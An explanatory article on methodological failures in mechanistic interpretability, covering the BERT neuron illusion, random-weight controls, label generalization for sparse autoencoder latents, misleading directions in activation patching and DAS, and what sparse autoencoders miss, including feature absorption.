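# Methodological failures in mechanistic interpretability

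## What is mechanistic interpretability, and how can a neuron seem to have a meaning it lacks?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that examines what happens inside a trained neural network to try to explain how it produces its outputs. Developers design a training process that adjusts a very large set of numbers until the network performs well. They do not write the network's internal procedure themselves, so they usually do not know how it works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the research into three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. The paper adds that researchers in the field have often treated their hypotheses as conclusions.

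### Activations, neurons and directions

Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT, Claude and other language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a long list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. The list at one point in the network, for one input, is called an activation. Researchers treat it as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

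A neuron is one entry in the list of numbers that makes up an activation. A direction is a line through the space of activations, and it may mix many neurons. It can also be written as a list of numbers. To measure how far an activation points along a direction, researchers multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. A single neuron is the direction with a one in that neuron's place and zeros everywhere else.

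The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes each layer as having an attention part, which mixes information across tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both add their output to the stream, so after any layer the stream equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats this sum as central to the field because it lets researchers split a model's computation into separate contributions.

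Here, a feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in French. Many researchers work from the hypothesis that models represent features as directions. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen".

In language models, a feature seems rarely to have its own neuron, and many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied one explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons. A space of *n* dimensions can hold only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles. Features represented by overlapping directions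 can interfere with each other, but this seldom happens if they are seldom active together.

Their small networks had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, a network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Reading a single neuron in such a network is misleading. Suppose one corner lies on the first neuron's axis. That neuron takes the value 1 when the feature at that corner is active, but also 0.31 when either neighboring feature is active.

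Superposition is sufficient but not necessary to produce polysemantic neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that features at right angles to each other also produce them if the features' directions aren't aligned with the neuron axes.

The simplest way to investigate what a neuron does is to collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they have in common. This can show that the neuron's activation is correlated with a pattern in some sample of text, but not whether the rest of the model uses the neuron. Showing causation requires an intervention, such as activation patching, in which a researcher replaces an activation in one run of the model with its value from another run and checks whether the output changes.

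### The BERT illusion

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for meaningful neurons in BERT, a language model from 2018. In their pilot, which used a single dataset, many neurons appeared to have clear and consistent meanings. Many of those meanings disappeared when the team tried a second dataset.

They ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through the standard BERT-base model, with no further training. The corpora were Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random subset of Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels. For each sentence, they kept the final-layer activation at a special token that BERT places at the start of every input. This activation is a vector of 768 numbers and is commonly used as a summary of the sentence. They then picked a neuron, sorted each corpus by that neuron's value, and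 read the top ten sentences.

For example, neuron 221's top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Anyone who had seen only this corpus would label it a neuron for song lyrics, or perhaps for that form of question. In the question-answering corpus, the top sentences opened with a date and described an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In the novels, they described people taking things out of bags and pockets, such as a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

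To see whether neuron 221 was unusual, the team collected sets of ten sentences. Some sets held the sentences that most activated a randomly chosen neuron, some held those that most activated a random direction, and some were drawn at random. Two annotators looked for patterns in each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random. A pattern was any property, such as topic or length, shared by at least three of the ten sentences.

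| Where the ten sentences came from | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) | 3 (12%) |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) | 0 |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) | 14 (48%) |

A random direction is an arbitrary mixture of all 768 neurons, and there is no reason to think that BERT uses it for anything. Yet random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, and their patterns were about equally strong, covering an average of 6.9 of the top ten sentences, compared with 6.8 for neurons. A clear theme in the top ten therefore cannot show that a neuron is a natural unit of the model. The annotators also found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora, so a neuron's theme was not stable.

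Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three sources. One is that each corpus occupies its own region of the activation space, so the most extreme sentences along any given direction come from a different region for each corpus. The regions are distinct enough that a simple linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus with high accuracy.

That explains why patterns change between corpora, but not why patterns appear at all. For this, the team points to the fact that sentences close together in BERT's space resemble each other. If the top ten sentences for any direction happen to be neighbors, they will share a theme. As evidence, the team compared the distances among the top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbors. The two sets of distances overlapped more for directions with a pattern (an average score of 0.026) than for directions without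 one (0.010).

The third source is the annotators, one of whom found 0.56 patterns per direction while another found 1.6. The team also checked whether a few odd sentences caused the illusion, since the most outlying 1% of Quora sentences supplied 48% of the top activations in that corpus. The illusion persisted when they removed the most outlying 10%.

From this they draw a distinction between three kinds of concept:

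- A global concept becomes more common as one moves along some direction, from any starting point.
- A dataset-level concept does so only inside the region that one corpus occupies.
- A local concept is a cluster with no direction. Sentences about mathematics may sit together although no line leads steadily toward more mathematics.

BERT does seem to have some global directions. The team divided sentences into five bands by a neuron's activation and counted common words in each band. Within a single corpus, the count rose or fell steadily across the bands for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. For 1.9% of pairs it did so in all four corpora, which would almost never happen by chance. So directions may still have meaning, but the study shows that lists of top examples are a bad way to find it, partly because one sentence involves many concepts and the ten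 most extreme sentences may share the wrong one.

The evidence is limited to one model and one vector per sentence, with only an informal look at earlier layers. Each corpus has between five and eight annotated neuron sets. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but a standard 95% interval around 20 out of 25 runs from about 61% to 91%. That interval is narrow enough to separate neurons from random sentences but far too wide to rank neurons against random directions.

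The choice of vector also matters. Elhage and colleagues usually reserve the word "neuron" for coordinates that the architecture makes special, as in the hidden layer of an MLP, where a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. The residual stream has no such coordinates, because rotating it and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would give a model that behaves identically. BERT's final-layer vectors also lack special coordinates, so it is not very surprising that their coordinates did no better than random directions. The study did not test hidden MLP neurons, which might have done better.

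In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) computed the artificial input that would most activate each of 924 neurons spread over all twelve layers of BERT. These inputs reached an average activation of 42.5, while the most activating real word reached 1.28, about 3% of that. From this they conclude that single neurons do not stand for words. But the artificial inputs lie far from any real word, so the gap is better evidence of what a neuron could do than of what it does on ordinary text.

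### Random controls

Bolukbasi's random directions are an example of a random control, in which researchers run the same analysis on something random to see what score it gives when there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the general case for such controls. The title refers to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis reported brain regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number.

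In the paper's narrow sense, a "dead salmon" is an explanation that an interpretability method returns for a system with no relevant mechanism, such as a network with random weights. The BERT illusion belongs to a wider family, because a trained BERT does contain mechanisms, but the top sentences failed to reveal them.

The proposed remedy is a hypothesis test. Researchers keep the architecture, replace the trained weights with random ones, apply the same method and record its score. They repeat this *B* times. If *k* of the random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is (1 + *k*)/(*B* + 1). With 20 random networks, the p-value is just below the customary threshold of 0.05 if none of them scores as well as the trained one.

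*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a labeled property from a model's activations. In one experiment, the property was whether a text from the film site IMDb was positive or negative. Probes on every layer of trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but the test could not distinguish them on any layer from probes on 100 randomly initialized copies of the model.

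In a second experiment, on parts of speech, only the middle layers of trained BERT beat the random copies. The other layers can still contain grammatical information, since much of it is already in each word's vector and remains after passing through random layers. Comparing trained BERT with the random copies therefore measures only what the trained layers add.

According to the paper, many of the fixes for these failures so far, including random baselines, are statistical controls that researchers introduced case by case. This is its answer to the objection that the failures belong to particular methods and that better methods will fix them. The paper exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses. It also calls the correction of dead salmons a low bar. Beating a random network rules out one alternative, but several incompatible explanations of the trained network may still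 fit the data equally well.

### Do labels hold on new data?

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing every interpretation on more than one dataset. That advice still applies, although much labeling work now concerns the latents of sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild an activation from a few active units out of a large dictionary. A language model now writes the labels, using top-activating examples.

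*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses a toy case to show why such examples cannot settle what a unit detects. The case has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit fires on the dogs and the cat, so the labels "pet" and "animal" both fit every picture that activates it. Only the pictures that don't activate the unit can distinguish the two labels. The paper also tests whether 18 methods of scoring labels give a lower score when a label is made far too narrow or too broad. Only five passed.

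Some published labels fail when tested on new text written to match them. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives an example from Neuronpedia, a public directory of latents and their labels. The directory described one latent as responding to web development instructions, but texts written to fit that description did not activate it, while texts about the programming language Dart did. Another latent was labeled as responding to third-person singular verbs, but its trigger was the word "Hates" in film titles. These are selected cases from a paper that offers a rival labeling method, so they don't show how common the problem is.

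*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) measured how often a latent seems to have a meaning it lacks under controlled conditions, using 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian can be written in Latin or Cyrillic, and a fixed rule converts one script into the other, so the script can change while every word stays the same. In Google's Gemma-3-27B model, Karne selected latents that fired on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose labels described content. He then counted how often these latents did not fire on other versions of the same sentence.

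At layer 53, the deepest he could check, the latents missed 7.3% of English paraphrases, 15.4% of the original Russian sentences, 25.6% of the Serbian sentences in Latin script, and 34.6% of the same Serbian sentences in Cyrillic. The labels did not show this, and a manual check of some of the failing latents found that the labels were largely accurate on each latent's top examples. This failure closely resembles that of neuron 221 but is milder, because most of the latents did carry over.

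The gap between languages may be smaller than these figures suggest. Selecting latents that had already fired on the English and Russian versions favors those two languages, so Karne treats the differences as upper bounds. This selection does not bias the comparison between the two Serbian scripts. A more general latent may also fire on the Serbian text instead, in which case the model has lost nothing and the only problem is that the label is too broad.

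New data can refute a description, as it did in all of these cases, but it cannot establish that the model uses the unit. Shi and colleagues write of the BERT study that a second corpus tests the wording of a label, and that whether the direction affects the model's behavior is a separate, causal question.

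## Can an intervention work for the wrong reason?

Interventions such as activation patching give stronger evidence about what a model uses than lists of top-activating examples do, but they can put the model into a state that ordinary inputs never produce. The model can then produce the output that a researcher's hypothesis predicts through a mechanism it does not normally use.

### Patching an activation, or part of one

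Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate activation patching with famous landmarks. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris".
2. Save the activation of one component, such as an MLP layer, from that run.
3. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activation with the saved one.

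If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where a landmark is.

A component's activation usually carries many properties at once, so researchers often want to know which direction within it carries the one they care about. In subspace patching, they replace only the part of the activation that lies along a chosen direction (or several) and leave the rest alone. Let v be the direction, written as a vector of length 1. Let act_A and act_B be the component's activations on inputs A and B, and let p_A and p_B measure how far each points along v. Patching from A into B then gives:

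patched activation = act_B + (p_A − p_B)v

Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) in 2023 to learn v. For each pair of inputs, researchers write down the answer the model should give if the patch transfers only the property in question. They then freeze the model's weights and use gradient descent to adjust an arbitrary starting direction until the patched outputs match those answers. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of test pairs for which the patched output matches the expected answer. Training depends only on the output, so DAS can learn any direction that yields the right answers, regardless of what happens between the patch and the output.

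### How a direction can mislead

A patch along v can work only if the two inputs differ along v and a change along v can affect the output. Makelov and colleagues point out that v can get these properties from two unrelated directions. One is a disconnected direction, along which the inputs differ but nothing later in the model responds to the difference. The other is a dormant direction, along which ordinary inputs all have about the same value, though later layers would respond to a change. Patching along either direction alone has almost no effect on the output, while patching along their sum can change it.

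To see why, take v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant)/√2, where the two directions are at right angles. Let d be the difference between A and B along the disconnected direction. A and B do not differ along the dormant direction, so p_A − p_B = d/√2. The patch adds (d/√2)v, which equals (d/2)v_disconnected + (d/2)v_dormant. Only the dormant half affects the model's output, and its size comes from a difference between A and B that has no effect on the output.

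The smallest example is a network with three hidden units that takes in one number, x, and returns one number. The input weights are (1,0,1), so the hidden state is (x, 0, x). The output weights are (0,2,1), so the output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. The network therefore copies its input through the third unit. The first unit is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant because its input weight is 0.

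We now patch from input 5 into input 1 along (1,1,0)/√2. The two hidden states are (5,0,5) and (1,0,1), so p_A = 5/√2 and p_B = 1/√2. The difference is 4/√2, so the patch adds (2,2,0). The hidden state becomes (3,2,1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The third unit, which normally carries the signal, still has the value 1, but a researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the patched direction carries the signal.

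### The test on GPT-2 Small

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The model reads a sentence that introduces Mary and John and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". It should predict "Mary" next. Wang and colleagues had already worked out much of how it does this. The attention part of each layer is divided into units called heads. Heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal into the residual stream that indicates whether the repeated name, here "John", was introduced first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to find and copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little.

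That MLP's hidden layer has 3,072 neurons and its output has only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer are disconnected and cannot affect the output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction for name order in this hidden layer and another in the residual stream just after layer 8. They tested both on new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

The main measure was the logit difference, the logarithm of the odds of the correct name against the repeated name. It averages about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the correct name. A fall of 100% makes the two names equally likely, and a larger fall makes the repeated name more likely.

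| Where they patched | Learned direction | Learned direction without its disconnected part | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer of the layer 8 MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

Patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the correct name, so the learned direction had an effect that the full activation did not. Most of that effect disappeared when the team removed the part of the direction that cannot influence the output. The residual-stream direction lost little of its effect when the team removed the part that the three main name-copying heads do not read. This second test is less exact, because the later layers together read the entire residual stream and no part of it is truly disconnected.

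Two further checks support the team's interpretation. First, the residual-stream direction has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name-copying heads' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Second, when the team replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they could still find a direction in its hidden layer with an even stronger effect than the original. An effective direction in the hidden layer is therefore not evidence that the trained MLP handles name order.

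Makelov and colleagues expect the problem wherever one component passes a signal to another through the residual stream and an MLP lies between them. The MLP's hidden layer receives the signal along with everything else in the stream, so some hidden direction will be correlated with the signal. The MLP's output weights can also produce almost any vector, including the one that the later component reads. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend checking more than the final output and using DAS on the residual stream, which all information at a token position must pass through.

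The same mechanism may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers that do not seem to store them. They used ROME, a method introduced by Meng and colleagues in 2022 that changes a fact, such as the Eiffel Tower's location, by altering one MLP's output weights. The altered layer adds a chosen vector to its output whenever its hidden activation points along another chosen vector.

Makelov and colleagues closely imitated ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL by intervening on a single direction. The effect almost disappeared when they removed that direction's disconnected part. An edit can therefore succeed even if the hidden activation only identifies the subject, because the edit itself connects that activation to the new answer. This is fine for an edit, which is supposed to change the model, but it is a mistake to infer from its success that the layer stored the old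 fact.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the algebra but reject the word "illusion". They argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test because it also rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, the intended direction is the third unit, (0, 0, 1). Removing the part that has no effect on the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from input 5 into input 1 with this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the intended direction keeps only 20% of its effect.

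The 20% figure holds only if the remainder is left at its reduced length. The patching formula assumes a vector of length 1, and Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales the remainder to that length. They expect rescaling to make the result worse, but direct calculation gives an output of 5, the full effect. The test is still unreliable in the toy network, because the misleading direction leaves a remainder along the same line and so also passes after rescaling. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the intended direction does.

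The toy network is therefore a poor place to settle the dispute. Makelov and colleagues already acknowledge in the original paper that the labels "disconnected", "dormant" and "faithful" are artificial in this network, because rotating the axes of the hidden layer makes the misleading direction the natural carrier of the signal. They reply that in GPT-2, a comparable rotation would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream, even though different components seem to do different jobs.

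Wu and colleagues also note that intervening on the learned MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of predictions. They consider this a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the sentences right and their own studies with DAS often reach much higher accuracy. They add that the logit difference can exaggerate small effects. If the probability of the correct name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference falls by about half, but the prediction stays the same.

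The average sentence is further from the borderline. It starts at odds of 33 to 1, and a 46.7% fall in the log-odds still leaves about 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated the objection, arguing that several components often supply the same signal and that three with effects this large would reliably change the prediction. Still, a researcher who required high accuracy would have discarded the MLP direction. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS, they got about 4% accuracy in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, so the two teams agree on where the name-order signal is.

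In the experiments on facts, the learned directions often did change the answer, but high accuracy would not have been enough. Wu and colleagues object that the original team trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so a direction could succeed just by making the model return the other answer. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) partly concede this in the version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* published at the ICLR conference, writing that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger, a developer of DAS, is an author of both that version and the reply, which suggests that the two sides differ more over interpretation than over results.

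The two groups disagree most about what the effect means. Wu and colleagues agree that it will be common, because nothing forces the differences between inputs to avoid directions that later layers ignore. They call this "a simple fact about the geometry of representations" and would treat well-supported cases as evidence of hidden causal structure. Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no definition of a true explanation, and that the MLP might contain two subspaces that both carry the signal and cancel each other out. They consider this second possibility unlikely, partly because misleading directions appear even with random weights.

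The patch shows that a direction can influence the answer, but not that the model uses that direction on ordinary inputs. The patch's reliance on a dormant part is evidence that the model does not.

### Harmless and harmful departures from normal states

Pushing along a dormant direction is one way to put a model into a state it would not normally enter. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show that such departures are common. They measured them for DAS, for patches that add the average difference between two classes, and for reconstructions by sparse autoencoders. In each case, the altered states differed from natural ones more than natural states differ from each other.

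A departure from natural activations is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect later computation. Grant and colleagues call it "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In one of their examples, a small network assigns an input to class A if any of three units is active. Natural A inputs activate the first or second unit, and no natural input activates the third. Adding the average difference between the classes to one B input gives the expected answer, A, but only by activating the third unit.

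Grant and colleagues reduced these departures by penalizing DAS for producing states far from natural states that have the intended properties. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter language model, moderate penalties reduced the departures without lowering accuracy. But the penalty acts on harmless and harmful departures alike, and the team had no general method for telling them apart.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, to create cases where the truth was known. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt and became active only when an intervention pushed the model into an unusual state. By switching the pathways off, Liu and Chen could tell which successful interventions had depended on them.

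Distance from natural states at the point of intervention, the obvious warning sign, did not identify successes that relied on a planted pathway. On a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at picking out these successes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Successes that used the pathway tended to be closer to natural states than genuine ones, perhaps because a small change was enough to trigger it.

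Liu and Chen got better results from a test further along in the model. They reran each intervention while holding every later MLP neuron within its range on natural inputs that give the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural.

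DAS readily found the planted routes. On the same task, when these routes involved out-of-range neurons, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on the routes. This result shows how DAS behaves when an easy shortcut exists, but doesn't measure how often trained models contain one. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on out-of-range neurons.

The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B on a grammar task. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the direction it had first learned and the activations' main direction of variation, 49 of its 154 successes depended on out-of-range neurons. The low rates elsewhere are only partly reassuring, because the same check detected at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which every neuron stayed in range.

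### When a part has more effect than the whole

An intervention can succeed because researchers have too much freedom in choosing what to patch. Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed that a sufficiently flexible nonlinear map between activations and variables can match any network to any algorithm, so a successful match is weak evidence that the network implements the algorithm unless researchers restrict the map.

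DAS usually learns a linear map, but Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show that patching along even a single direction can overstate what a network does. They asked why patching a learned part of an activation often changes the output more than patching all of it. Let Δ be the difference between the activations on the two inputs, and let w be the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to each coordinate. To first order (treating the rest of the model as linear), patching the whole activation changes the output by w·Δ. Patching along a unit direction d changes it by (w·d)(d·Δ). Over a complete set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to w·Δ. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the combined effect of the other parts has the opposite sign.

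In the three-unit network, patching the whole hidden state from input 5 into input 1 raises the output by 4. The misleading direction (1,1,0)/√2 contributes 4, the direction (1,−1,0)/√2 contributes −4, and the third unit contributes 4. The −4 arises because patching along (1,−1,0)/√2 pushes the dormant unit the opposite way, not because the network contains a separate mechanism. Patching the misleading direction has the same effect as patching the whole state, so the size of the effect would not reveal that the direction is misleading.

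In GPT-2, patching the learned MLP direction lowers the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP activation raises it by 8%. To first order, the rest of the activation must therefore raise it by about 54.7%. Patching the whole activation transfers everything the MLP computes about name order, yet it does not move the output in the intended direction, so the entire 46.7% is an excess over what the network produces there. An excess does not by itself make a direction wrong. Patching the residual-stream direction also lowers the logit difference more than patching the whole activation does (140.7% compared with 123.6%), but the network does produce most of that effect at that point.

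Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to the training objective. DAS is usually trained to raise the probability of the intended answer, which favors directions with ever larger effects. Makelov and colleagues trained DAS on the logit difference, which has the same tendency. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS on 90 tasks in fourteen models, starting with the last state before the output, where patching the whole state has the same effect as swapping the entire input. DAS exceeded that effect in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where they had found that a single direction could exceed it. Its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. When they changed only the objective, training DAS to match the effect of swapping the input, its effect differed from that target by a median of 3.0%.

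Deeper inside six smaller models, DAS had a larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. Setting DAS's target to the whole activation's effect at each location again removed most of the excess. At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output even though patching the whole activation had no significant effect in the intended direction, either alone or together with one other part of the sentence. Most of these changes were small, and the median was 4% of the effect of swapping the input. About three quarters of their combined effect depended on changes in attention, which Liu and Chen's test of MLP neurons does not cover.

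Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether such effects should be called illusions. They advise reporting the effect of patching the whole activation alongside the effect of every learned direction. If only the learned direction changes the output, they recommend not treating its success as evidence that the network uses that location. The comparison takes a few extra runs of the model and does not rely on the first-order approximation, but it measures only the size of an effect and does not establish whether a direction is the one that carries the property.

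## What do sparse autoencoders miss, and are their units the model's own?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to undo superposition by finding the directions a model uses for its features. An SAE learns a large dictionary of candidate directions from unlabeled activations and rebuilds each activation by adding up a few of them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation, x, into a list of numbers, z, with one entry for each latent in the dictionary. The decoder has a direction for each latent. It multiplies each direction by the latent's value and adds up the results to give a reconstruction, x̂. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the basic version as:

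z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Here W_enc and W_dec are matrices of learned weights, b_pre and b_enc are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes this loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₙ|)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which drives most latents to zero on any given input, and λ sets how much sparsity counts relative to accuracy. Many newer SAEs, including Gao's, replace the penalty with TopK, a rule that keeps the *k* largest latents and sets the rest to zero.

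If a model's features are directions and only a few are active at once, learning those directions should be an efficient way to rebuild its activations. A 2023 study conjectured that a large enough dictionary would contain the model's "true features", according to Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. But neither term of the autoencoder's loss measures whether a latent matches a feature of the model.

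### What the reconstruction leaves out

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs each activation with some error. The size of this error is easy to measure, but even a small error may greatly affect the model's output. Researchers therefore also run the model with the reconstruction in place of the activation, and measure how much worse it predicts the next token.

When Gao and colleagues replaced an activation in OpenAI's GPT-4 with its reconstruction by an SAE of 16 million latents, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4. The same SAE scored 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from setting the activation to zero. Setting it to zero is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

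Gurnee (2024) reported that SAE errors harm a model's predictions more than random changes of the same size to its activations. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) describes two follow-up studies in which this gap disappeared when the activation was moved in the direction from one real activation to another, instead of in an arbitrary direction. Models seem unusually insensitive to changes in arbitrary directions, so Gurnee's comparison probably made SAE errors look worse than they are.

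### Two meanings of "dark matter"

In a 2024 note, researchers at Anthropic called features "dark matter" if they are so rare that no SAE has learned them yet. Larger SAEs learn some rare features that smaller ones miss. Leask and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which a larger SAE had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked.

Engels and colleagues use "dark matter" to mean all the variance in activations that an SAE fails to explain. This includes features the SAE has not learned, and may also include variance that no sparse dictionary could capture. Gao and colleagues had already found that their formula for how error shrinks with dictionary size fitted better with a constant term, which represents error that remains however large the dictionary gets.

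Engels and colleagues investigated what the error consists of by testing whether a linear formula could predict it from the original activation. They used published SAEs for three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, fitting the formula on 150,000 activations and testing it on about 97,000 others. The formula explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length, often over 90%, and 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector itself, often about half.

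The SAE reconstructions were about 10% too short, but this does not explain the result, because the predicted errors did not point closely enough along the activations. The team concludes that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large subspaces. Larger SAEs also had their biggest errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

The rest of the error, which the linear formula could not predict, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as dictionaries grew at a fixed level of sparsity. The team suspects that it contains few features that the original SAE failed to learn. Their evidence comes from training a new SAE on each part of the error. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These gaps are modest and come from the errors of a single SAE.

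The nonlinear part was also hard to reduce. A stronger encoder cut the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. The outputs of SAEs on earlier components predicted only 4% to 14% of it.

Engels and colleagues suggested giving SAEs a small extra channel for dense structure, which is active on most inputs. *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, a 2026 conference paper by Deng, Jin and colleagues, tested this idea on Google's Gemma-2-2B. Adding a 24-dimensional channel alongside the dictionary reduced the number of latents that fire on a large share of inputs by up to 84%. Removing what the channel had captured multiplied the model's prediction loss by 7.5, compared with 2.8 for removing the 24 directions of greatest variance.

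On this view, part of the activation matters to the model's output but is unsuited to sparse coding, so a larger dictionary would be the wrong remedy. The evidence that this part matters comes from deleting part of the activation, and some of the resulting damage may come from the unnatural state this creates.

### Feature splitting and absorption

An SAE's latents may not match the model's own features, even in the part of an activation that the SAE reconstructs. As dictionaries grow, one latent often breaks up into several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. For example, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe an SAE with separate latents for words starting with uppercase L and lowercase l. Feature splitting does little harm if researchers can still find all the pieces.

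Feature absorption is harder to notice. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S. It fired on most such words but not on "short", even though the model can spell it. A latent for that word fired instead. Its direction was only slightly aligned with the "starts with S" direction from a linear probe. But it fired about five times as strongly as the general latent usually would, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction.

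Setting the "short" latent to zero had a large effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After the team removed the "starts with S" component from this latent, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. The "short" latent was therefore supplying the first-letter information expected from the general "starts with S" latent.

Absorption occurs because it lowers the training loss. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are two features at right angles, f₁ and f₂. On the word "short", each is present with strength 1, so the activation contains f₁ + f₂.

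- **Separate latents:** Each latent has the value 1, so the sparsity penalty is 1 + 1 = 2.
- **One merged latent:** Its direction is (f₁ + f₂)/√2, which has length 1. It needs the value √2 to give f₁ + f₂, so the penalty is √2, or about 1.41.

Both reconstructions are perfect, so the merged latent has the lower loss. This calculation assumes every decoder direction has length 1. Developers usually impose this rule because an SAE could otherwise shrink the penalty by lengthening its decoder directions and lowering its latents' values. In their proof, Chanin and colleagues instead let the merged direction grow to length √2, which cuts the penalty from 2 to 1. A TopK SAE has no penalty, but merging still frees one of its *k* places.

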